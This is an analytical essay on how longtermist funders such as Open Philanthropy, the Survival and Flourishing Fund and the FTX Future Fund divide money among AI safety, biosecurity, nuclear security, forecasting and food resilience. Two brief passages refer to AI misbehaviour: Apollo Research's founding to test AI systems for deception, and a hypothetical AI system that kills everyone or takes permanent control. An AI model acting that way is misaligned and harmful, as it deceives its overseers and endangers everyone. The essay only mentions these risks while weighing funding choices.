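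By 2022, Zabel was confident enough in the results to spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating programmes people could apply to. She began to treat the time of committed staff and grantees as scarcer than money. She thought she had hired too slowly and asked grantees for too much information. She also worried that the team would favour grants with impressive numbers or famous names over more careful work with a few exceptional people.

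Zabel is probably right that the team learns less from a fifth evaluation of the same grantee than from the first. But she also estimated that the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. With differences that large, it isn't enough to know that the programme works on average. Her other reason for changing course, that a lot of longtermist money was then available, became weaker later that year when FTX collapsed.

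### MATS

One of the programme's best-known successes is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people in AI safety research under experienced mentors. It began as a side project of students connected with Stanford. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy first funded MATS in 2019 with a $250,000 grant, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

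By January 2026 MATS had 446 alumni, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, so 80% would be about 357 people. Some have started organisations. Marius Hobbhahn paused a machine learning doctorate to attend MATS in early 2023, decided that nobody was testing AI systems for the kind of deception that worried him, and founded Apollo Research to do so. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", which had given him time to develop the idea and find his first colleagues.

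The 80% figure reflects both how well MATS trains its fellows and how well it chooses them, and the two are hard to separate. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes including MATS, found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and only two had published the response rates behind their claims about outcomes. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field without MATS. Also, a job that goes to a MATS graduate might otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

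The audit would compare people who were barely accepted to a programme with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be almost equally promising, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. Staff could look up most of the careers online. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. When a commenter suggested choosing some fellows at random, he objected that weaker cohorts could be damaging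 with only a few years left before very capable AI. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to finding out what rejected applicants went on to do.

MATS is targeted work because it trains people to research one risk, and most of them go on to do so.

### 80,000 Hours changes its focus

80,000 Hours is harder to classify because it changed its focus while its funder kept supporting it. The charity had advised people on careers in many causes, although it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In April 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.

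80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for the change: AGI might arrive within a decade, there was still time to influence laws and norms, and the charity didn't have enough staff to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. It planned to leave its old articles online but do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Its job board would still include jobs in other causes if they met a higher standard, and staff would still cover subjects such as biosecurity where AI affected them.

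The charity acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. The charity now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above one half.

One response, *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, said the decision might be justified but expressed unease that a general introduction to doing good had narrowed with so little consultation. Others complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the choice between causes as settled. Arden Koehler, a staff member, answered that every organisation has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. This is true, but a careers adviser's choice of goal also affects the people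 it advises. A fifth of respondents to the 2023 survey had named 80,000 Hours as a main influence, and many of them came to it before they had chosen a cause.

A 2020 grant to 80,000 Hours was fairly broad, judged by the paths open at the time, though it leaned strongly towards AI. A 2026 grant for its new work is mostly targeted, even though the recipient and the description "careers advice" are the same.

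### Can trained people change subject?

This makes it reasonable to count much of capacity building as indirect AI spending. MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, are among the team's biggest grantees, and 80,000 Hours now focuses on AI safety too. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, where they would have encountered several causes first. Now people more often encounter AI safety straight away.

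The best reply extends Karnofsky's point that researchers can move to new problems when the technology changes. They could also retrain to work on another threat if it came to look worse than AI. Kidd, for example, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after reading a book by Ord. Another commenter on Bergal's post knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk.

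These examples show people moving into AI, but moving out may be harder. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that organising and training work offers "relatively weak career capital outside AI safety", because other employers may not understand its importance. It adds that organisers learn to manage people and start projects, which is useful almost anywhere. The reply is therefore stronger for organisers than for specialised researchers, and the programmes mostly train researchers. Kairos and Constellation, two of the organisations that run them, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of AI safety fellowship.

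To estimate roughly what the flexibility is worth, suppose a programme trains 100 people for AI safety. There is a 20% chance that another risk later proves more urgent, and a quarter of the trainees could then switch and be useful. On average, the programme supplies five people to work on the other risk (100 × 20% × 25%), and none until the need has become obvious. A programme that placed 20 of its 100 people in other fields at the start would have them there even in the years when few others were paying attention.

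People also need someone to pay them, and a researcher who switched from AI to biosecurity in 2025 would have moved to a field with much less funding. People can change subject, which makes training more flexible than most AI grants, but that only makes a grant broad if the people it supports have real alternatives when they choose their work. Some student groups and effective altruism conferences still offer those alternatives. The team has not published a breakdown of its $150 million, so it is unclear how much went to them.

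### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to broad work in the original sense, since better predictions could improve decisions about war, disease or almost anything else. Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund paid for prediction platforms, tournaments and research on making forecasts more accurate. Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in risks from AI and biotechnology, where a bad judgement could be disastrous. The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, but Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, such as its AI fund.

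The fund's last call for proposals shows how hard it is to sort such grants by subject. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* called for AI systems that make forecasts, and for tools such as fact-checkers that help people reason well. Staff expected most of the projects to help with both everyday and momentous decisions, and only a minority to deal directly with catastrophic risks. Although the call had AI in its title, the work was broad by its routes to impact, because AI was the means and the benefits could reach any field.

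They had planned to spend $8–10 million on it. Less than three weeks after applications closed in February 2026, they announced that the fund was winding down and that they expected to support fewer projects than planned.

One argument for moving forecasting into other funds is that a team working on AI knows which predictions it needs and can check whether anyone uses them. The move wouldn't necessarily end forecasting, but an AI fund has little reason to pay for a platform with questions about wars, epidemics and elections. Projects that help with AI are the most likely to survive, and their funding may then be counted in AI totals.

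### Science, policy and economic growth

The largest commitments to general progress are now outside the catastrophic-risk programmes. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, which will spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million and other donors matched it, according to *New focus area abundance and growth*. The fund averages $40 million a year, about a quarter of what the capacity-building team granted in 2025. Some of its work is not new, because the fund took over existing grantmaking on housing and innovation policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025).

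Coefficient Giving lists science, innovation, clinical trials, housing, energy and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its plans) among the fund's subjects. In housing, for example, many academics in the 2010s believed that restrictive planning rules raised the cost of homes, but hardly anyone was campaigning to change them. Berger made small early grants to groups that were. He now credits Open Philanthropy's grantees with leading successful campaigns in New York and California that will allow hundreds of thousands of new homes.

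The official reasons for the fund are that growth has transformed living standards and could greatly improve health and wellbeing, and that research brings very high returns to society. None of these reasons depends on the far future. The same is true of the reasons for the Global Growth Fund, a newer programme for low- and middle-income countries. A separate fund for effective giving and careers helps people into useful careers, but it raises money chiefly for global health and development. Coefficient Giving credits it with more than 60 grants and over $30 million since 2022.

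These programmes resemble broad work, but, as with the health grants, staff choose them for nearer benefits. Beckstead argues that growth that only brings the same future forward by a few years matters much less than a change in where the world is heading. Cheaper housing in California would probably only bring the same future forward. A government that is better at carrying out its plans might change where the world is heading, if it also handled a pandemic or a dangerous technology better. A longtermist choosing among the fund's subjects would therefore have reason to favour state capacity over housing, even if housing raised living standards more over the next twenty years.

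## What is left for pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes?

Biosecurity, which covers pandemics, biological weapons and laboratory accidents, is Coefficient Giving's second targeted cause, after AI. No funder of similar size supports work on nuclear war or on feeding people after a global disaster. Some organisations in those fields have shrunk, and others have moved to AI work.

### Why biosecurity became the second cause

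When Berger ranked biosecurity first in 2014, he liked that one programme could address both an existing danger and one that might become much worse. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people, and another could come at any time. In an early review titled *Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving staff guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat, but they also thought scientists might one day create a pathogen far more harmful than any that had evolved.

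Few philanthropists worked on the problem. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million on it between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped, and two other large foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had also stopped funding it. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, the only foundation that staff knew had a dedicated programme, spent about $1.5 million in 2011. The US government spent far more, about $5.6 billion in 2012, though less than a tenth of that went to programmes devoted solely to the problem. Berger saw an opportunity in the government's budget, because a small grant might influence how officials spent a much larger sum.

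He thought nuclear weapons could do comparable harm, but passed over them because other donors already funded that work.

By early 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff also favoured biosecurity because they expected preparation for natural pandemics to bring visible benefits, which might help sustain the longer-term work. But they saw a risk that a programme with short-term results would neglect the larger threat. Staff looked briefly at food security, which several kinds of catastrophe could disrupt, but found little agreement about which projects were promising.

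The programme then concentrated on the worst cases. In the talk *Biosecurity as an EA cause area*, Zabel (2017) described deliberate attacks as the most likely source of a global biological catastrophe, ahead of natural outbreaks and accidents. This is compatible with the earlier review, because an engineered pathogen is more likely to threaten civilisation even though influenza may be the more likely pandemic.

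In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving again concentrated on engineered threats and warned that AI could make new biological weapons easier to develop. Its *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* includes safeguards on AI and biotechnology alongside clean air and protective equipment. Some biosecurity grants are therefore partly AI grants.

### Four defences

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, has a plan with four parts: protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and rapid medical countermeasures. *The four pillars*, an EA Forum post that draws on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, gives the reasoning. The plan relies on the facts that every pathogen has to get into a human body and that one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely. Another way to prepare is to list the dangerous pathogens and develop a vaccine or drug for each. That suits natural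 diseases, but a determined attacker could use an unlisted pathogen, or alter a listed one so that the drug fails. Soviet weapons scientists worked on a hybrid of smallpox and Ebola, and on plague resistant to more than 15 antibiotics.

The lungs are the hardest route of infection to block, so the first part of the plan is a stockpile of elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. A typical one blocks at least 99% of particles. If two people wear masks that also filter the air they breathe out, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them (1% × 1%). The masks would go to the people who keep power stations, water systems and hospitals running while everyone else stays at home. Estimates of how many such workers the United States needs range from 12 million to 45 million.

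The target is 30 million respirators for the US by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or less than about $17 each. At $50 each, a price the plan uses elsewhere, they would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make such masks for less than $5, so the target may be possible if these masks fit and filter well enough.

The second part, "biohardening", means keeping pathogens out of buildings or killing them inside. The tools include air filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapour. Households might also improvise, for example by using a furnace fan to push air through wall insulation, though this is speculative. The work would succeed if randomly chosen people, with a guidebook or an AI assistant, could convert a building within two weeks. It might cost $5–10 million a year.

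Detection comes third, because people will put on masks only if they know there is a threat. HIV spread for decades before anyone discovered it, and an airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before it was noticed. Laboratories can look for unknown pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. The aim is to recognise any new pathogen a month before it has infected most people. If infections double every three days, laboratories would have to notice it when about 0.1% of people have caught it, because nine more doublings (27 days) would bring the figure to about half. Early programmes might achieve this for less than about $100 million a year.

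These three defences would buy time for the fourth, a vaccine or drug that scientists develop after they have identified the pathogen.

All four count as targeted work when classified by their route to impact, since they help only against disease, but they differ in how many diseases they would cover. The narrowest elements are for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In the worst case, these bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and dust.

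| Defence | Ordinary influenza pandemic | Engineered virus that spreads between people | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Useful | Useful, especially for essential workers | Useful, but may need stronger filters |
| Filters and ultraviolet light in shared buildings | Useful | Useful | Essential |
| Improvised clean rooms at home | Little added value over staying apart | Little added value over staying apart | Their main purpose |
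| Sequencing to find unknown pathogens | Some use, though sick people soon reveal the outbreak | Most useful if symptoms appear late | Useful |
| Rapid vaccines and drugs | Useful | Useful if they can be made to work | Uncertain |

Most of the plan would therefore help in a familiar kind of pandemic. Only the home clean rooms and the strongest masks depend heavily on the most extreme scenario for their value, and the clean rooms are among the cheapest items.

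### Did the money distort the field?

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that Open Philanthropy was drawing her colleagues towards the wrong danger. An EA Forum discussion of the same name quotes her article, *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, at length. Biosecurity also covers natural disease, accidents and reckless research, and Lentzos ranked global catastrophes among the least likely of its concerns. Yet Open Philanthropy's money, she wrote, was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity". She feared that the change might be irreversible and that it had happened faster than scholars could examine it.

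Lentzos (2017), in *Ignore Bill Gates*, objected to the attention that Gates was bringing to bioterrorism. One participant in the forum discussion summarised her view as being that terrorists have neither the ability nor the motive to use powerful biological weapons, and that talking about terrorists draws attention away from governments. In 2014 she had argued that building a dangerous virus from scratch was hard, and that even experts struggled to make existing pathogens more harmful.

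*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) had already answered the objection that extinction is unlikely. Using rough estimates that counted future generations, it found that work on extinction risk could be more cost-effective than existing biosecurity work, even on conservative assumptions.

For a longtermist this is a good answer, provided the probability isn't vanishingly small. If it is right, the grants do some good by moving some experts to the worst risks. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* supports it, noting that existing work on biodefence and public health often overlooks risks of this size. But the answer does not justify moving everyone, because the tenth expert on engineered pandemics probably adds less than the first, and the laboratories and clinics that experts leave still have accidents and outbreaks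 to deal with.

It is unclear how many experts moved. The person who started the forum discussion had talked to biosecurity researchers and reported that they were pleased to have a major new funder but wary of the sudden change, and that some established researchers had redirected their work. This is second-hand evidence from an unknown number of people, though it is consistent with Lentzos's account. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund had given a little over $260 million in total by March 2026, according to a copy of its page at Longterm Wiki. The US government spent more than that in 2012 alone on programmes devoted entirely to biosecurity. A private funder can still greatly influence independent researchers, who have few other places to apply for money.

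Some of the grants also fall outside Lentzos's criticism. Open Philanthropy listed $1 million for an influenza antiviral and about $428,000 for drugs against henipaviruses, a natural group that includes Nipah virus. A respirator works equally well against a natural virus and one made by a terrorist or a government. Her scepticism about terrorists is more damaging to grants whose only purpose is to stop amateurs from making weapons. The case for those grants depends a lot on whether AI makes such weapons easier to make than they were when she wrote.

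### Nuclear security after MacArthur

The usual estimate is that philanthropic funding for nuclear security fell from about $50 million a year to $30 million after the MacArthur Foundation, one of its largest donors, left. Yearly figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, which the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* reproduces, fit that estimate. They average $52 million from 2016 to 2021 and $30 million for the last two of those years. But they also show that funding rose before it fell, from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018. It then dropped to $49.8 million, $33.5 million and $27.2 million in the next three years.

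MacArthur announced its departure in 2021, so most of the fall came before the announcement. The 2018 peak may include large grants meant to last several years. MacArthur also gave a final $30 million over three years to ease its exit, so Toma (2022) expected the gap to open only after 2023, and to be about $5 million a year once new funders such as Longview had joined. That estimate came before the collapse of FTX, whose foundation had planned to put about $10 million a year into nuclear work. Longview had only around $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023. The real gap was probably larger than Toma expected.

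Some money has since returned. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, announced a joint fund with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) puts the initial commitment at up to $10.2 million, with up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie. The full amount would be about $5 million a year, roughly the size of Toma's gap, but some of Carnegie's share might have gone to nuclear work anyway.

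Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), eight of the twenty grants it announced that January came from the joint fund's call for proposals. These first grants were smaller, at $300,000 to $450,000 each, and total about $3 million. The projects include war games about limited nuclear strikes and a model of the full consequences of a nuclear war. Neither announcement gives a total for the field, so it is unclear whether funding has recovered to its level before MacArthur left.

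Carnegie is the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security and has given about $180 million since 1983. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to Resolution in 2026, was $160 million.

Berger's reason for passing over nuclear weapons in 2014 is therefore much weaker now. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants in 2025 were more than twice what all philanthropists gave to nuclear security in 2021. Governments spend far more on both, but they are unlikely to pay for independent criticism of their own nuclear policies.

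The better argument against nuclear grants is that they may achieve little. Evaluators hired by MacArthur found no clear path from its strategy on weapons-usable uranium and plutonium to its longer-term goals. They did not assess the wider nuclear field, so their finding supports choosing different nuclear projects as much as it supports leaving the field.

### ALLFED's appeal

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on how to feed people if a nuclear winter, an extreme pandemic or a collapse of infrastructure cuts off normal food supplies. In 2024 it submitted 16 academic papers and advised several governments, including those of the UK and Argentina. Its main funder for years was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the end of 2024, the fund told ALLFED to expect far less money because the fund was shifting towards AI safety.

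In 2025 ALLFED's co-founder, David Denkenberger, appealed on the EA Forum for $800,000. Without new money, he wrote, ALLFED would have to halve its budget and make large staff cuts in June. Open Philanthropy had never funded it. When donors asked why, ALLFED replied that several teams there had considered its request and found no fit, without giving a direct reason.

Denkenberger accepted that AI safety should get more money in total, but thought the next dollar would do about as much good at ALLFED, even if transformative AI was only a few years away. Food research could still be useful on such short timelines, although they leave less time for a nuclear war or volcanic winter to happen first. AI might itself cause a disaster that disrupts food supplies, for instance by making a nuclear exchange, a pandemic or a cyberattack on infrastructure more likely, and food research would then help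 people survive a failure of AI safety.

How plausible this is depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose AI safety receives $350 million a year, about what Open Philanthropy committed in 2025, and resilient food receives $1 million, a figure invented for illustration. Suppose also that if both had received the same amount so far, the next dollar would do more good in AI safety. The faster returns diminish, the larger that advantage must be for AI safety to remain the better choice at these funding levels.

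| Returns | η | AI must start out better by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| The GiveWell model | 0.375 | 9 |
| Ten times the money, twice the good | 0.7 | 60 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 350 |

Denkenberger's claim is quite easy to believe under the logarithmic curve that Open Philanthropy has used by default. It is much harder to believe under the GiveWell curve, since many longtermists would consider AI more than nine times as important. The logarithmic curve may also overstate the value of funding a very small field, because the first few dollars can achieve little if nobody will use the research.

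The claim also depends on what an AI catastrophe would look like. Better food plans would help after a cyberattack that stopped deliveries for months, but they would do nothing against an AI system that killed everyone or took permanent control. A longtermist would also need reason to think that famine could damage civilisation permanently, because a famine followed by recovery within a century or two would matter much less on a scale of millions of years. Donors who mainly want to save people now alive don't need to believe this, so ALLFED's case may be stronger for them than for the longtermists it was appealing to.

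Gifts that donors mentioned in public replies included about $6,000, 1,000 New Zealand dollars and $100. ALLFED did have to shrink.

### Did AI displace other causes?

The main evidence that AI displaced other causes comes from changes at particular organisations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and ALLFED both shrank. The Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI, and Good Ancestors and Global Shield moved almost entirely to AI work. But Rubens found that Open Philanthropy's funding for other long-term risks held steady.

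Rubens counted only Open Philanthropy's grants, so his total could not reflect ALLFED's loss or MacArthur's exit. The total could also stay steady while money shifted among causes. If, hypothetically, biosecurity funding grew from $50 million to $65 million while funding for all other risks fell from $20 million to $5 million, the total would stay at $70 million, but the smaller fields would lose three-quarters of their money.

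The clearest case of AI work taking money from other causes is at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because ALLFED learned of a cut and the reason for it at the same time. The case is much less clear in nuclear security. MacArthur had its own reasons for leaving, and the growth of AI funding explains at most why longtermist donors did not replace it. At Open Philanthropy, biosecurity funding grew alongside AI funding, and Berger's 2026 letter mentions no fund that lost money to AI.

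It is hard to tell why organisations moved to AI. Their staff may have followed the money, or they may have changed their minds about the risks, as Karnofsky did. Grant labels can also obscure how much money moved. Open Philanthropy gave Global Shield $2.32 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general but listed the grant under AI. A researcher who relied on that label would count general work as AI work, and might overestimate how much money had left the other risks.

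To settle the question, a researcher would need each organisation's yearly income from each funder since about 2019, adjusted for inflation, with biosecurity separate from the smaller causes. Staff time spent on AI would measure an organisation's work better than its grant labels. The dates of the cuts would also help explain them, since cuts in late 2022 and 2023 would point to the collapse of FTX and the fall in Meta's shares, while cuts in 2024 and 2025, when AI budgets were growing quickly, would point to AI.

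Funders' records of rejected applications would be the best evidence of what they would have done without AI. If staff rejected a food or nuclear project that had met their funding standard in earlier years, and gave the money to AI work instead, then AI displaced that project. If the project had never met the standard, AI's growth probably made no difference to it.

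## Have other longtermist funders chosen differently?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its 2025 money to AI. The FTX Future Fund, which lasted less than a year, had given only about 15% to AI by June 2022. Most of the new money donors expect to give in 2026 is for AI. But several of these funders share staff, advisers and grantees, so their agreement about AI is weaker evidence than agreement among independent funders would be.

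### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

Jaan Tallinn supplies the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants but leaves most of the judging to evaluators called recommenders. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part in 2025. A computer simulation combined their opinions with Tallinn's.

Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. In a 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between. Recommenders then argue with one another and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he would value letting each of them direct more money.

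The simulation distributes the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. Each step's money goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to what that recommender considers the best remaining use. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar for an AI laboratory is worth 10 points, with each further dollar worth steadily less until the value reaches zero at $1 million. The first dollar for a food charity is worth 4 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at $500,000. If the recommender has $600,000 to direct, the laboratory gets all of it, because every dollar there is worth at least 4 points. If the recommender has $1,050,000, the laboratory gets $800,000 and the charity gets $250,000, and another dollar would then be worth 2 points at either.

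The recommenders don't vote, so an organisation can get a large grant because one or two of them are keen on it. In 2025 MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000. The three Freedom Track recommenders contributed $1,561,000 of this, and the six Main Track recommenders contributed the other $46,000. A "synthetic" recommender, which used the average of everyone's curves, directed about a tenth of all the money.

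This method should produce variety, since a single recommender who cared about nuclear war could fund work on it, but Tallinn chooses the recommenders and decides how much to trust each one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also describes both of its specialised tracks in terms of AI. The Freedom Track is for work on stopping AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for work on using AI to help people with little power. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommenders, who could support applications of any kind, directed $14.0 million. The fund had expected $2–4 million.

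### Where its money went

An outside analyst looked at the websites of the 89 organisations with 2025 recommendations and gave each one or two causes, based on its work over the previous two years. For each cause, he calculated a minimum by counting only organisations he was confident worked mainly or entirely on it. For the maximum, he added the full amount for every organisation that did some work on it. His best estimate was the average of the two.

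| Cause | Best estimate | Minimum | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | 6% |

Averaging two extremes is crude, but it makes little difference here because AI's share is between 82% and 89% whichever figure one uses. Nearly all the grants were for general support, so an organisation's recent work is a fair guide to what its grant will fund.

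Outside AI, a few organisations account for most of the money. The biosecurity minimum is the sum of the recommendations for SecureBio and SecureDNA, and SecureBio receives the money for both. The minimum for other catastrophic risks is a single $30,000 recommendation for ALLFED, which had asked donors for $800,000 that year. "Everything else" includes forecasting, fertility, longevity, mathematics and effective altruism community building. The forecasting platform Metaculus received a $750,000 recommendation, more than four times the estimate for all catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity.

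About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was matching pledges, which organisations receive only if they raise money from other donors. The final payments may therefore be smaller than the amounts in the table, and divided differently.

The analyst had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied, with more money for nuclear risk, resilience to disasters of all kinds, policy outside AI and research on how to choose causes. He thought AI was already the largest cause in those rounds but did not receive a majority of the money. He had not counted them in the same detail. His quicker count for 2024 put AI at about $15.0 million of $18.3 million, or 82%, so most of the change he described must have come before 2024. The cut that ALLFED learned of at the end of 2024 fits his account. He also noticed that many past grantees had moved to AI, which would raise the AI share even if the fund kept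 supporting the same organisations.

The fund's size has changed too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* give totals of $2.0 million for its 2019 round, about $19 million for the two rounds of 2021 and $42 million for 2023. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The 2024 total was about $24 million, including $4.1 million from a special round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed way of building controls into AI chips.

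For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, with 30% of it in three new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It said it wanted to diversify the kinds of organisation it supports. It scheduled the main round's results for September and the new rounds' results for the end of November. If the fund divided the main round's money as it did in 2025 and funded no AI work in the new rounds, AI's share would fall to about 60%.

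The fall may well be smaller. The climate and animal welfare rounds are open to any work in their fields, but the organisers are particularly interested in projects that involve AI. They justify the self-enhancement round partly as a way for people to keep pace with AI. Even so, these rounds have their own recommenders with experience in the subject, and a climate project does not compete with an AI laboratory for the same money.

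### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was the nearest thing to a large, deliberately mixed longtermist portfolio. Run by Beckstead, it opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. The fund's interests included AI, biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism.

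A reader pointed out that economic growth was an unusual interest for effective altruists, who had generally preferred targeted work. The fund answered that it had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological catastrophe, but thought its ideas on growth were also good for the long term. It added that its staff disagreed about the order of priority.

By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

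| Area | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| AI | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million | 8% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8 million | 6% |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million | 5% |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3 million | 2% |
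| Great power relations | 6 | $2 million | 2% |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1 million | 1% |
| Space governance | 7 | Under $1 million | Under 1% |
| Other | 17 | $16 million | 12% |

"Epistemic institutions" are organisations and tools that help people find out what is true. In forecasting, for example, the fund gave $2 million to start the Swift Centre, a team of professional forecasters, and invested $1 million in the prediction platform Manifold Markets. It spent about $31 million in total on epistemic institutions, growth, exceptional people, values, great power relations and general research. This was more than it spent on AI, even without counting its spending on effective altruism.

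Some of the other money may have led to AI work, as it did at Open Philanthropy. But even if all the grants for effective altruism and exceptional people counted as AI, the AI share would be about 48%. The Future Fund gave effective altruism about 1.7 times as much as AI, while Open Philanthropy spent about equally on the two in 2022, so the Future Fund was less concentrated on AI even by that year's standards.

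Much of the difference came from the fund's own staff. The fund had given more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend largely as they saw fit. AI received about $11 million of the regrantors' $31 million, or 35%. Another $5 million went to AI through a public call for applications. Subtracting both from the fund's AI total leaves about $4 million, or roughly 5% of the $73 million in grants that staff arranged. The figures are rounded, and more than half the regrantors had not yet made a grant, so the 35% reflects the choices of the more active ones. Still, staff making large grants mostly funded other work, although regrantors with small budgets found plenty of AI projects.

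Size probably explains part of this. The 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the total, so a few decisions about large organisations mostly determined the split. AI received more grants than any other area, but they averaged about $260,000, compared with $1 million for biological risks. A funder hoping to spend up to $1 billion in a year also has more reason to spread its money, as the example of the laboratory and the food charity suggests.

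The public call was a partial disappointment. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4%. Staff had hoped entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism would start projects able to spend tens of millions of dollars a year, but most of the promising applicants already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the movement. Interest in broad work was therefore not enough to create large projects in it. Staff had begun planning to recruit founders directly, much as Berger later did at Coefficient Giving.

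By 1 September 2022 the fund had committed over $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). The June breakdown covers less than two-thirds of that total. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's team resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund had planned to review its regranting after October and to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants more thoroughly. The portfolio shows that longtermists with a large budget once chose a mixture of broad and AI grants, but the fund closed too soon for anyone to learn whether its broad grants did more good than its AI grants.

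### Smaller funds and donor advisers

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It usually gives $5,000–200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Despite its general name, it concentrates on catastrophic risks, especially AI and pandemics. A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders put its AI safety grants at about $3 million for 2025, but this is a rough guess because the fund had not published a payout report in a long time. Individual donors supply part of its money, and Open Philanthropy and other institutions have historically supplied a substantial part.

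Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so its spending depends on what they will support as well as on its staff's opinions. It has separate funds for frontier AI and for digital minds (the possible welfare of AI systems), and it has also supported work on nuclear weapons. Anyone can contribute to its pooled Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund's staff follow changes in risks and in other funders' spending and can make urgent grants within days, so they can respond when another donor leaves a field, as MacArthur left nuclear security.

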